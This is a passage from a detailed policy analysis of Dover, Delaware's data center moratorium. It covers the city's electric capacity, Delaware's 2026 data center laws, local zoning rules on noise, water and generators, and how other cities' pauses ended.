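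These figures show that a megawatt usually supports more jobs in a factory than in a data center, but they don't show that a data center would keep the factory out. The factory needs only 2 MW, so Dover could probably serve both unless they needed the same crowded substation or the city couldn't buy more power. Waddell's department has to determine whether either is the case, with figures for each substation.

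Dover would also lose out by saving power for employers who don't come. If its peak keeps rising by 2 MW a year, ordinary growth won't use 35 MW until the 2040s. The hydrogen plant could use some of it much sooner, but capacity that sat idle for 15 years would bring the city no jobs or revenue.

The draft suggests that permanent rules might include minimum employment standards. A standard of even ten jobs per megawatt would exclude almost every data center, and perhaps the hydrogen plant. Dover could instead reserve a few megawatts at the sites most likely to attract factories, and offer data centers only power that the city can interrupt on summer afternoons. That would keep power available for the employers Hall has in mind without leaving half the system's capacity unused in January.

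## Writing the permanent rules: what Delaware's legislature, counties and towns have chosen

The study that Dover's August draft requires is supposed to lead to permanent rules. Other Delaware governments spent much of 2026 writing rules on many of the same subjects, and Dover could use some of their zoning language almost unchanged. But the state's strongest ratepayer protections appear not to cover customers of a city-owned electric company, so Dover would have to write its own.

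### Which state laws reach Dover's utility

Governor Meyer signed three data center laws on August 26, two weeks after Dover's committee first discussed a pause. All three took effect at once, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026).

House Bill 445 requires a large data center to supply all its own electricity by its tenth year of operation. The facility can build up to that level gradually under a plan its owner files with the Public Service Commission, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026). The owner can build power plants or buy power from plants owned by others. The original bill accepted only power generated in Delaware, but Marble's *Delaware General Assembly roundup* (2026) reports that an amendment allows power from nearby states.

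HB 445's threshold for data centers is 30 MW, according to a computer-generated summary in BillTrack50's *DE HB445* (2026). A single 35 MW data center in Dover would be just large enough for the bill to cover. But the 35 MW in Dover's draft may be the total for several projects, and two 17 MW data centers would each be exempt unless the state counted them together, which the bill allows in some cases. A developer could also stay exempt by building a 29 MW data center, which would still add more than a sixth to Dover's summer peak.

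Part of the supply has to be renewable or nuclear, and the required share follows a state standard that reaches 40 percent in 2035. A 35 MW data center that averaged 85 percent of its peak would use about 260,000 MWh a year, and 40 percent of that is about 104,000 MWh. Solar panels in Delaware produce very roughly 1,500 MWh a year per megawatt, so supplying that amount with solar alone would take about 70 MW of panels on some 400 acres.

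New power plants would ease the regional shortage that has raised capacity prices, but they would do much less to relieve the power lines serving Dover. The requirement is annual, so a data center could generate a surplus in spring and still draw 35 MW from the city on a July evening. Power from Pennsylvania would also have to reach Dover over transmission lines that already carry most of Delaware's supply. The original in-state rule would have addressed the transmission problem more directly, but it would have cost developers more.

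The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 445* (2026) endorsed a version of the bill in June that would have let a facility connect once a quarter of its generation was running. The other three quarters would have had to come from other sources until the new plants opened.

House Bill 233 puts large users in their own rate class and assigns them, wherever possible, the cost of the wires, capacity and studies they require. The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 233* (2026), written before the final votes, lists terms that are tougher than Ohio's: contracts of at least 15 years, five years' notice before leaving, exit fees and payment for at least 90 percent of contracted capacity regardless of use.

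However, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 233* (2026) applies to "regulated utilities," and Dover's city-owned utility is not one. Under state law, the Delaware Public Service Commission does not supervise municipally owned utilities or their rates, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. The commission's *Regulating Investor-Owned Utilities* (2017) describes its authority the same way. Unless lawmakers changed that general rule in 2026, House Bill 233 does not protect Dover households, and they would get similar protection only if the city council adopted it.

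House Bill 445 is harder to classify because it puts the main duty on the data center, regardless of who delivers its power. A facility of 30 MW or more in Dover would therefore probably have to comply. The law also lets the commission regulate "electric suppliers" to protect reliability. The Delaware Code's *Title 26, Chapter 10. Electric Utility Restructuring* counts a city as a supplier if it sells power outside its limits over another company's lines, except to the extent that it was doing so before February 1999. Dover sells a lot of power outside its limits, but mostly over its own lines, so the commission probably has no new authority over the city's utility. Dover's lawyers should get a written answer from the commission during the moratorium.

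The third law, House Bill 310, denies large facilities the state's job-creation tax credits and reductions in license fees. It removes a state subsidy that would have made little sense for a building with about one permanent job per megawatt, but it wouldn't change what Dover collects or spends.

| State measure | Whom it binds | Would it cover a 35 MW data center on Dover's system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
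| House Bill 445: self-supplied power | Data centers of 30 MW or more | Probably |
| House Bill 233: separate rates and long contracts | Regulated utilities | No |
| House Bill 310: no job-creation credits | Large facilities | Probably |
| Proposed charges for users of 25 MW and up | Delmarva Power and its customers | No |
| Senate Bill 353: statewide moratorium | Every issuer of permits | Probably, but it failed |

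The proposed charges come from the same case in which the commission paused large users' connections in fall 2025. Both apply only in Delmarva Power's territory, according to the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *Delaware PSC Opens Docket for Large Load Tariff, Pauses Interconnections* (2025). House Bill 233 then gave regulated utilities 180 days, until February 22, 2027, to apply for the new rates. The commission must then review their applications.

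This gap may have made Dover more attractive to developers. In early 2026, a company that wanted 35 MW from Delmarva faced a connection pause and the prospect of a 15-year contract, while Dover had neither. No public evidence links this difference to the calls to Dover's officials, but it is a more plausible incentive than a buffer rule on county land that nobody had applied to use.

Senator Buckson's statewide moratorium would have covered both kinds of utility. On the same night, he argued that lawmakers also needed more time on House Bills 233 and 445. Spotlight Delaware reported that Senate Democrats blocked the moratorium without comment. Even if it had passed, it would have ended three weeks before the deadline for the new rate applications and well before Dover could finish a study of its own system.

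### Project Washington

Most of these measures began as a response to Project Washington, a 1,200 MW data center campus that Starwood Digital Ventures wants to build on about 580 acres north of the Delaware City refinery. Dave Carter, the New Castle County councilman who wrote the county's data center rules, estimated that the campus could use 8 million to 11 million MWh a year. WHYY reported that all of Delaware's electric customers use about 11.3 million.

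Carter introduced his ordinance in August 2025 amid the backlash against the project. Representative Frank Burns, who opposed the campus because he saw it as a danger to the grid, introduced the bill that became House Bill 233. The public advocate cited the project's size to explain why the commission needed a special rate.

By June 2026, Delaware had five data center proposals that together could double the state's electricity use, according to Spotlight Delaware. DNREC (2026), the state's environmental department, hired Siemens Energy and Synapse Energy Economics to model the effect on wholesale prices and reliability. Siemens simulated how the grid operator would run power plants with the added demand. The average wholesale price could rise by more than 80 percent, WHYY reported.

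Dover would face such an increase too, since it buys nearly all its power. If the $41.9 million the city budgeted for energy this year rose by 80 percent, that would add about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $41 a month for a home using 900 kilowatt-hours. Dover's fixed-price contracts would delay the effect, and some of the five projects may never open. Still, $41 is many times the few dollars a month that a single 35 MW customer would probably add to or take off that household's bill.

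In February 2026, Delaware's environmental department blocked the Project Washington campus under an older law, the Coastal Zone Act, which restricts heavy industry near the shore. The department objected to the project's plan to use diesel generators for backup power. It was concerned about large quantities of stored diesel and the risk to the Delaware River and Bay, according to Chadds Ford Live's *New Castle County Council Approves New Data Center Rules*.

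Starwood disputed that the campus would be a major polluter and appealed. The appeal was pending in March 2026, when Spotlight Delaware wrote that it could take months or years. The refusal covered the first half of the project. The second half needs its own coastal approval and a county council vote to rezone the land.

Most of Dover lies west of the coastal zone, where an applicant would not have to pass this test. The city would have to set any limit on diesel storage there that is stricter than the ordinary fire and environmental codes.

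### Three sets of local rules

New Castle County's council voted 12 to 0 to adopt Ordinance 25-101 on March 10, 2026. Kent County followed in July with a shorter ordinance, modeled partly on the rules in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. The City of New Castle's *Ordinance No. 2026-568* (2026) is the most detailed of the three, but it was still a proposal when it went before the city's planning commission on August 31.

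| Subject | New Castle County | Kent County | City of New Castle (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where | Two kinds of industrial zone | Two industrial zones, by right | One industrial district, case by case |
| Distance from homes | 1,000 feet, or 500 with a noise study | 300 feet | 1,000 feet from residential zoning, schools and daycares |
| Noise | No louder than the level before development | A fixed limit | No more than 5 decibels above background |
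| Water | Closed-loop cooling, or reclaimed water | Statement from the water provider | Closed-loop cooling, statement and drought plan |
| Electricity | Not a main subject of the final rules | Statement from the electric provider | Proof of enough grid power or on-site generation |
| Generators | Energy-efficient models | No specific rule reported | Low-emission models, tested in daytime |
| Closing down | Owner sets money aside | No specific rule reported | Owner files a plan |

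The largest practical difference is the required distance from homes. A building 300 feet square needs about 17 acres without homes if the buffer is 300 feet, and about 100 acres if it is 1,000 feet. New Castle County has large industrial tracts where a site that size might exist, but Dover covers only 24 square miles and might have very few sites left under a 1,000-foot rule. The city should draw the buffers on its zoning map before it votes. If no site remains, the rule would be a ban, and the council should debate it as one.

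The City of New Castle measures its 1,000-foot distance from any part of the facility, including generators, cooling equipment and fuel tanks. Dover should do the same, because the noisiest machinery often stands outside the building. New Castle's definition of a data center also includes this equipment, as does Rochester's proposed definition.

Other parts of the New Castle text need revision. Its preamble mentions "decommissioning security," but the rules require only a plan for removing the buildings, not funds to pay for it. An owner who went bankrupt could be unable to carry out the plan. New Castle County's requirement to set funds aside is better.

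The utilities' statements show whether enough water and power exist before officials spend months on a site plan. In Dover, the power statement would come from the city's own Electric Department, which might gain from selling the electricity. An independent engineer could check the department's figures at the applicant's expense. Kent County's rule may also involve Dover, because the city's electric territory extends far beyond city limits. If someone proposed a data center on county land that Dover serves, the county would need a statement from Dover on how the project would affect its electric system.

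New Castle County also had to decide whether its rules would apply to projects already under way. Councilman John Cartier proposed applying them back to August 5, 2025, while Councilwoman Janet Kilpatrick wanted language protecting existing projects and warned of lawsuits without it. Councilman Kevin Caneco replied, "We're probably getting sued either way." Both amendments were withdrawn, and the council exempted pending projects but allowed them to comply voluntarily. The exemption covered six to eight developments, according to Chadds Ford Live. Project Washington has indicated that it will follow the rules anyway, though neighbors would find it hard to enforce that promise.

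### Water

Data centers can use a lot of water because evaporation is a cheap way to remove heat. Google's data centers consumed about 8.1 billion gallons in 2024, up from 6.1 billion the year before, WHYY reported. They used about 30.8 million MWh of electricity in 2024, or roughly 260 gallons of water per MWh. At that rate, a 35 MW data center averaging 85 percent of its peak would need about 190,000 gallons a day, about the same as 630 homes using 300 gallons each.

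The U.S. industry average is lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimates for 2023 work out to about 100 gallons of water per MWh. At that rate, the Dover example would use about as much water as 240 homes. Virginia's legislative audit commission also found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more.

So water is probably a smaller problem for Dover than electricity. The same 35 MW data center would use as much power as about 25,000 average homes. Dover could still underestimate peak water demand if it relies on the daily average, since an evaporative system uses most of its water in hot weather, when residents are watering their lawns. The City of New Castle sensibly proposes asking for peak demand as well as the yearly total.

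New Castle's city and county ordinances both rely mainly on closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid through pipes instead of using it once. But a building can have a closed loop indoors and still pass the heat to an outdoor tower that evaporates water. The city defines a closed loop as a system in which the cooling medium stays in a piping circuit, and that might allow such an arrangement. The county's ban on open-loop cooling addresses the problem more directly. Dover could avoid the argument over definitions by limiting water use in gallons per day.

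Such a limit usually increases electricity use, because cooling with dry air takes more power than evaporation. The difference is greatest on hot afternoons, when demand on Dover's electric system is already at its peak. New Castle County lets developers evaporate reclaimed wastewater, which saves both drinking water and power. That would be difficult in Dover, because the city's sewage goes to a county treatment plant near Frederica, and a developer would have to pay for a long pipe.

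Residents also worry about private wells. At a 2025 hearing on New Castle County's rules, one speaker described a woman in Mansfield, Georgia, who said a nearby data center had ruined her water supply. Meta, which owns the data center, says a groundwater study it commissioned found no harmful effect. Her case doesn't settle what would happen in Delaware, but it shows a gap in the rules, because a limit on cooling water doesn't protect wells from damage that construction or pumping might cause. Testing nearby wells before construction would at least give both sides a baseline.

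### Noise

Most data center noise comes from cooling fans, which run all night. Officials usually measure it in dBA, a decibel scale adjusted to human hearing. An increase of 10 dBA sounds about twice as loud. A quiet suburb at night is typically around 40 dBA.

Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The noise would therefore be about 10 decibels louder at a house 300 feet away, Kent County's minimum distance, than at one 1,000 feet away. The difference may be somewhat smaller in practice, because a long row of fans is not a compact source. Kent County's vegetative buffers would not make up for it, because they need to be only six feet tall and even a thick belt of planting blocks little sound.

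Carter's first draft in New Castle County set a limit of 55 decibels. The final ordinance relies instead on an existing county rule that noise may not exceed the level before development. On a quiet site this rule is much stricter than 55 decibels, though WHYY called the ordinance watered down. Beside a highway that already produces 65 dBA, it is looser. The rule is also ambiguous in a way that Dover should avoid. A data center exactly as loud as the existing background would raise the combined level by 3 decibels, but a developer could argue that the data center's own noise did not exceed the earlier level.

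The City of New Castle limits the combined increase in noise to 5 decibels, which people would notice on a quiet night but is far from a doubling of loudness. The city can order new measurements after a complaint and make the owner fix the problem. This is the better model for Dover because a developer's noise study is only a prediction.

The dBA scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, a common complaint near data centers. The Sierra Club's Delaware director, Dustyn Thompson, told WHYY that long exposure can cause sleep disturbance and heart problems, and that berms and trees do not stop the sound effectively. Evidence on traffic noise supports a link between chronic noise and both conditions, but researchers know much less about data center noise.

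New Castle's proposal screens for low-pitched noise by comparing the dBA reading with an unadjusted one. If they differ by more than 20 decibels, the applicant has to show that no harm will result. The test would catch a deep hum at 63 hertz, where the two scales differ by about 26 decibels, but not the hum of electrical transformers at 120 hertz, where they differ by only about 17. Dover could cover transformer hum by setting separate limits for each band of low frequencies, which the New Castle text already requires the applicant's study to measure.

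### Backup generators

Data centers keep generators, usually diesel, for power failures. A 35 MW facility might have 14 generators of 2.5 MW each, plus spares. At full output, those 14 would burn nearly 60,000 gallons a day, so storing two days' supply would require tanks holding about 120,000 gallons.

Most of these engines run only for testing and maintenance. Virginia's audit commission estimated that data center generators produced about 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a far smaller share of its soot. Since that region has more data centers than any other, one facility in Dover probably wouldn't change the city's air much in an ordinary year. Neighbors might still notice the exhaust, especially during a long outage.

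The City of New Castle would require "Tier IV" engines, the cleanest federal class for large diesels, or equally clean gas engines. Federal limits allow large Tier IV generators to emit 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. The older class allowed for emergency power can emit up to 6.4 grams, including a small amount of unburned fuel. If all 14 generators ran for 50 hours in a year, Tier IV engines would cut the total from about 11 metric tons to a little over one. New Castle County's requirement for "energy-efficient" generators is much weaker, because an engine can use little fuel and still have dirty exhaust.

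Noise is a harder problem. A generator in a good insulated enclosure is commonly rated at about 75 dBA at 23 feet. By the distance rule, that falls to 42 dBA at 1,000 feet, so a single engine being tested would probably meet New Castle's 5-decibel limit in a quiet neighborhood. All 14 running together would clearly exceed the limit, reaching about 54 dBA at that distance and 64 dBA at Kent County's 300 feet. Testing one engine at a time between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the hours New Castle proposes, would solve the problem of routine noise. For a rare blackout, a temporary exception is more reasonable than requiring the data center to shut down.

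At the state level, House Bill 445 requires large data centers to get a quarter of their backup power from renewable sources, or half if they open before they can generate all their own electricity, Marble reported. A new 35 MW data center subject to the higher share would need 17.5 MW of renewable backup, perhaps from solar panels and batteries, and could use half as many diesel generators.

One New Castle clause would work badly in Dover. It forbids operators to use emergency generators for "peak shaving" or demand response, which reduce the load on the grid when demand is high. The ban limits diesel exhaust on hot, smoggy days, but those days also include the hours when cutting demand would lower Dover's capacity charges. Dover could keep the ban on diesel and require operators to use batteries or slow their computing instead. A company that could do neither should not get the city's cheaper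 rate for interruptible customers.

### By right, case by case or not at all

Kent County's by-right approval requires no public hearing. Developers know the rules before they buy land, planners can process applications quickly, and no commissioner can demand favors for a vote. But officials cannot refuse a bad project for a reason the ordinance leaves out, which is a serious risk with a new kind of building, particularly when the ordinance is as short as Kent County's. Residents and some commissioners objected to by-right approval on the night the county adopted it.

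Sarah Kiefer, the county's planning director, said the Levy Court could require every data center to seek a conditional use by amending the ordinance, according to Spotlight Delaware. WBOC reported that Commissioner Sweeney was already pursuing that change in July, when the county's lawyers were still reviewing a moratorium or ban. No Delaware government is publicly known to have followed Dover with a moratorium since October.

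The City of New Castle's proposal would require case-by-case approval from the Board of Adjustment, which hears requests for special exceptions under the zoning code and could add conditions on noise, water and energy. This approach makes sense when the harm depends heavily on the site. It also takes longer, and board members may have to judge an acoustical model or a power study with little technical help. Rejecting a project solely because of public opposition would be risky, since an applicant who met the written standards could appeal.

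Harrington's council rejected that route on August 17, when it turned down an ordinance that would have made data centers a conditional use in manufacturing zones. The council could still have refused any project under the ordinance. Without it, developers can't build data centers in the city at all. Hale reported that the council had set the measure aside about ten months earlier to study data centers. Vice Mayor Darrin Simpson still felt that "there's just so many unknowns," and Councilman Tony Williams saw no benefit for Harrington.

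A small town has a good case for refusing data centers. It may lack the staff to review a large project and the electricity to serve one, and a clear refusal saves everyone money. Harrington's experience also suggests that months of study may leave Dover's council members no more confident than before. That is less likely if they decide at the start what they need to know, such as how many megawatts each substation can spare.

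Hale reported in early September that Frederica was also leaning toward a ban. The argument against a ban is that it treats every data center alike, even though a half-megawatt server building for local hospitals would cause few of the problems residents fear from a 35 MW one. A ban would also give up revenue from a large customer willing to pay its full costs and cut its demand on summer afternoons.

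Dover could set different rules for data centers of different sizes. It could allow server buildings under 1 MW by right, since they resemble other light industry, and require case-by-case approval above that. For anything over 5 MW, the council could also insist on voting on the electric service agreement in public. A project that met all the zoning standards would still need a power contract that protected other customers.

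City zoning can't govern data centers on the county land that Dover's utility serves, so the permanent rules should include a policy for the whole electric service territory. The council could adopt that policy as part of the utility's terms of service.

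## How other pauses ended: new rules, extensions and bans

Most of the cities that paused data centers before Dover underestimated how long it would take to write rules on noise, water, generators and electric rates. Of four cities whose initial pause terms ran out by December 2026, only Aurora, Illinois, had permanent rules ready. Lexington, Kentucky, and Charlotte, North Carolina, each extended their pauses by about a year, and Cleveland was preparing to add three months. None of the four let its pause lapse or turned it directly into a ban.

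| City | First term | Result | Projects that were waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | 180 days, to late March 2026 | New rules on March 24 | Two routes to proceed during the pause |
| Lexington | 144 days, to October 31, 2026 | Extended to October 31, 2027 | One expansion held up |
| Charlotte | 150 days, to November 5, 2026 | Extended to October 18, 2027, at the latest | Three exempt, one held up |
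| Cleveland | Three months, to October 16, 2026 | Extension to early 2027 expected | Unclear |

### Aurora finished in six months

Aurora, west of Chicago, had hosted data centers since 2012 and knew which problems it wanted to fix. Its zoning code treated them as warehouses, so they needed little review. Complaints about noise grew as larger data centers opened and expanded, according to IPM Newsroom's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches* (2026).

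When Aurora's council imposed a six-month pause in September 2025, it told staff to report findings and recommendations to two council committees within three months, leaving three months for debate. Four senior officials, covering development, zoning, sustainability and law, did the research and drafted four ordinances, according to the City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). They also ran a public survey and held an open house.

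A slide presentation by the City of Aurora (2026), dated six days before the vote, explained that if the council missed its deadline for new rules, the city would treat data centers as before, with no public input or council approval. The City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026) reports that staff invoked a one-time 30-day extension in case the council needed it, but the council adopted the rules anyway.

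Every new data center in Aurora now needs a public hearing and a council vote. The rules prohibit evaporative cooling, limit noise and vibration, and allow operators to test only two backup generators at a time. Existing data centers have to report their energy and water use every year and measure their noise.

New data centers must also install either renewable power equal to 25 percent of their peak demand or batteries that can supply half of that peak for 15 minutes. For a 35 MW data center, that means 8.75 MW of solar panels on roughly 50 acres, or a 4.4 MWh battery that would fit in one or two shipping containers. Most developers would presumably pick the battery. In Dover, the battery would do little to reduce capacity charges, because over a full hour it could supply only 4.4 of the 35 MW.

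To avoid waiting for the rules, a developer could ask Aurora to process an application conditionally during the pause or could file a hardship appeal. When the rules passed, the city had five data centers operating and five more in development.

Dover can copy Aurora's timetable for zoning rules, but Aurora had an easier job because an investor-owned company, Commonwealth Edison, delivers its electricity. Aurora's staff never had to study substations or write an electricity rate for large customers.

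### Lexington started over, and Cleveland ran short of time

Lexington's council voted for a pause on June 9, 2026, just after a newspaper reported that a data center developer had bought a former Lexmark property. "We found out when the public found out," Councilmember Liz Sheehan said, according to lexingtonky.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* (2026). WEKU (2026) reported that the buyer, DartPoints, planned to expand a data center already on the site. Dover is less likely to be surprised this way, because anyone who needs 35 MW has to call the city's own Electric Department.

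Sheehan expected the city's zoning review, already under way, to finish within a couple of months. The Planning Commission had 60 days to review the rules. Residents filled several rooms at its July 30 hearing, and the commission tightened the draft that night, adding caps on data centers' size and capacity, according to WEKU's *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers* (2026). It then sent the draft to the council, but several commissioners complained that 60 days was too short for such a complicated subject, according to WUKY's *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington* (2026).

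The council held its own hearing on October 6. The review had seemed nearly finished in June, but on October 8 the council voted 11 to 0 to extend the pause by a year (LEX 18, *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027*, 2026). The council also advanced an amendment to stop treating "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use (City of Lexington, *Data Centers in Lexington*, 2026). Snyder's *Lexington city council fast-tracks action to prohibit data center development* (2026) describes related measures that would restart the city's approach to regulation.

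DartPoints had paid $29 million for the property, WUKY reported. Unless the company qualifies for an exception, it will have waited almost 17 months for permits to expand. Owners like DartPoints, which bought a working data center before anyone proposed the pause, are the most likely to have a serious complaint.

Cleveland paused new data centers for three months, with the option to extend the pause by up to three more. Castele (2026) reported in *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers* that, four days before the first term ended, a council member said the city needed another 90 days to draft its rules. On October 14, Oprea (2026) reported in *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027* that an extension was coming. It would use nearly all the extra time allowed.

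A smaller Ohio city, Niles, extended its own pause on November 4, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Niles passes data center moratorium extension* (2026).

### Charlotte: 150 days that became 16 months

Charlotte planned its pause more carefully than the other cities but still missed its deadline. North Carolina law required some of that planning. A city that declares a moratorium must explain why the alternatives were inadequate, justify the length, and publish a schedule of what it will do during the pause.

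Charlotte's staff first briefed the council on May 11, 2026, and most speakers at a May 26 hearing supported a pause. The council unanimously approved the 150-day pause on June 8. Councilmember Dimple Ajmera said it gave the city time "to do our homework," according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026). The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allots 75 days to research and 75 to writing any new rules and taking them through a hearing and a vote.

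The research half went mostly as planned. The city's sustainability office led a team from the planning, water and legal departments and the county's public health staff. On July 9 the city convened a focus group that included the Catawba Riverkeeper, commercial developers, neighborhood leaders and a vice president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, worked with the city on a report about data centers' effects. But the report did not directly recommend changes to Charlotte's rules, and the city would soon need such recommendations.

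On August 3, day 56 of Charlotte's 150-day pause, city staff presented a plan for a 20-member task force. Each council member would choose one person, and staff would add others from advisory groups and business districts. The task force was to study nine sections of data center policy in seven meetings between August 14 and September 24, according to the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026). The first meeting would fall on day 67, and the last would leave the city six weeks to draft an ordinance, hold a hearing and vote.

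Charlotte's task force asked for more time before it had finished its meetings. At a September committee meeting, members said they needed to hear from more residents, coordinate with state agencies and study other cities' policies. The committee recommended up to nine more months, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*. Meanwhile, the city ran a survey, an online comment map and six public sessions, four in person and two by video, but had no draft to show people.

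By October 12, the night Dover passed its moratorium, the proposed extension of Charlotte's pause had grown to 11 months. At a hearing that evening, residents asked for the longer pause and workers asked the city council to lift it, according to Turner (2026), in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents*. On October 26, ten days before the deadline, the council unanimously extended the pause to October 18, 2027, at the latest. Councilmember Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option, according to Turner (2026), in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*.

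This was partly because Charlotte has limited power to regulate data centers. Under a 2024 state law, cities need property owners' consent to reduce what those owners may build, so Charlotte can't prohibit data centers in zoning districts that already allow them. Staff also concluded that the building code prevents the city from requiring a particular cooling system. The city can ask developers for plans on noise, water, energy and decommissioning, but it would probably have to hire outside experts to review them. Council members said they were mainly waiting for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026).

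Dover and Charlotte are both waiting on their states. Dover's prospects are better because Delaware has already passed its main data center laws, while Charlotte's state legislature may not pass anything.

The pause has also stopped very little. A June presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026) listed four data center projects in progress, and only a 3 MW facility that needed a rezoning was on hold. It accounted for less than half of 1 percent of the four projects' expected power. State law exempted the other three because they had approved rezonings or were already in permitting. They were a campus of 300 to 500 MW, a 400 MW campus and a 12 MW building uptown.

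That was bound to disappoint people who wanted quick relief from data centers, though a pause can still shape what comes next. Dover had no publicly known application on file, so it may have acted early enough to avoid Charlotte's problem.

During the extra year, Charlotte plans to keep the task force going and hire a consultant to write detailed requirements and policy language. The new deadline is about two weeks before the city's next mayoral election, which Fahey expected to be very competitive. Candidates may find it easier to promise another extension than to defend a set of rules.

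### How common pauses are, and what voters decided in November

No federal agency counts local data center moratoriums, but Charlotte's staff listed those in North Carolina. By June 8, 2026, when Charlotte passed its own, 13 cities, towns and counties in the state had passed one, 12 of them since February. None was initially set to last more than a year, so Dover's 18 months would have been the longest on the list. Charlotte was the only one of the 13 whose code already defined a data center.

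Any such count depends heavily on what it includes. A news search for "moratorium" would also find Troutman, North Carolina, which Fahey reported was partway through a 30-month pause because of limited wastewater capacity, not data centers. A list of moratoriums passed can also include some that are no longer in force. The first terms of at least four of the 13 in North Carolina had ended by August, and the list doesn't show whether they were extended, replaced by rules or allowed to lapse.

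Voters in some places went further on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states that would restrict data centers, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. A city near Niles was among the places that voted on a ban, and the day after Niles extended its pause, the Tribune Chronicle suggested that another city in the county might soon do so too.

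These results show that data centers are unpopular where people have organized against them. They are weaker evidence of national opinion, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only after a local fight. Dover's council could therefore find it harder to pass permanent rules allowing data centers in 2028 than it was to pass the pause in 2026, even if the power study is encouraging.

### Do pauses drive investment away?

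Linda Parkowski's worry that Dover would look closed for business is common. In Lansing, Michigan, where the council passed a 182-day pause in July, some residents feared that developers would go to other cities. Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a plumbers and pipefitters' union, told the council that the pause could hurt the economy and made the city seem "unwilling to hear any new ideas," according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

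Deep Green withdrew its plan for a downtown data center in Lansing in April, after months of argument. The city council received a draft moratorium later that month, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that a pause drives developers away. Uncertainty and local opposition may have been enough to end the project. If so, a city with no rules and an angry public can lose a developer without declaring a pause.

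DeKalb, Illinois, offers better evidence for the objection. The city has a Meta data center and a second large project on the way, and it requires little of either beyond ordinary zoning standards. City Manager Bill Nicklas told IPM Newsroom that moratoriums stop development for a year or two and that cities should trust the people who do this work for a living. He said DeKalb is largely enjoying the revenue. But the nearest homes are half a mile to a mile from the Meta site, which makes a relaxed approach much easier than it would be in Dover, a city of 24 square miles.

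Aurora is the best evidence for the argument that pauses give cities time to write rules without ending investment. Tracey Vacek, its planning and zoning director, said the new rules had not kept data centers from coming. Edged, the company behind DeKalb's second project, also has a project in Aurora, where it agreed to install electric vehicle chargers as a community benefit. But Vacek helped write the rules, they were only months old when she spoke, and some of Aurora's projects were in development before the council adopted the rules. A better test will be whether developers propose new projects over the next few years.

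In Memphis, which has attracted large data centers from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the council voted down a one-year moratorium and passed a shorter one, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026).

Nobody has compared a large number of cities with and without pauses, so the size of the effect is unknown. As a rough estimate for Dover, the hypothetical 35 MW customer would bring in $2.6 million to $3.9 million a year in electric payments (after costs) and property tax, so a delay of the full 18 months would cost the city about $4 million to $6 million.

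Making the developer pay for its own lines and substations was worth another $1.6 million a year in that example. If the council used the pause to adopt that one rule, the city would make up the loss in two and a half to four years of operation. If the developer won't wait, Dover would give up $2.6 million to $3.9 million every year, but would also avoid the risk of a $20 million loss if the customer closed early. Parkowski's advice to finish sooner than 18 months is sensible either way, because a shorter delay costs less and gives a developer less reason to go elsewhere.

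### Dover's first eight weeks

As of early December 2026, no study, task force or consultant for Dover's pause is publicly known. The latest published news about the moratorium itself is Hale's report of October 18. Dover's pause has run for about as long as Charlotte's had by August 3, when Charlotte had a staff team, had held a focus group and had dates for a task force. But Dover has used only a tenth of its time, compared with more than a third for Charlotte at that point, so it isn't late yet.

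Money is the more immediate concern. The August draft set no budget for the study, and the city adopted this year's budget before the moratorium. If the council waits for the next budget year, starting July 1, 2027, a consultant could begin with a little over nine months left in the moratorium. If the city needs a framework for its rules by about November 2027, the consultant would have only four months to study the electric system. The council could avoid this by amending the current budget this winter.

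Dover also needs a deadline for a first draft. Aurora allowed three months for findings, which worked well because the council still had three months to debate them. Lexington's 60 days were too short, and Charlotte held most of its public meetings without a draft. Without an earlier deadline, a busy Electric Department could easily put the work off until 2028.

Extensions are common, so one would not prove that Dover had failed. Charlotte had to show good-faith work and new facts to extend its pause, while the August draft would require Dover's council to find only that more study was necessary. Dover also has less excuse for needing an extension, because its first term is longer than Charlotte's or Lexington's pause will be even with the added year. A second extension anywhere would strongly suggest that officials had stopped trying to write rules.

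The last warning sign is a project that moves outside the area a pause covers. Caroline County's one-year pause in Maryland could not stop a data center under consideration in the town of Federalsburg. A resident at the county's meeting told WBOC that she supported the pause but was sad that it did not cover her town. Dover has the reverse problem, because its electric system extends beyond the city limits, where its moratorium does not apply.

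No developer is publicly known to have left Dover for a neighboring town since October, though one could still choose Smyrna, Milford or either of the county's two candidate sites. The Electric Department would be among the first to know if a developer chose county land in its territory. The council could ask Waddell to report any request from such a developer in public, without naming the company.
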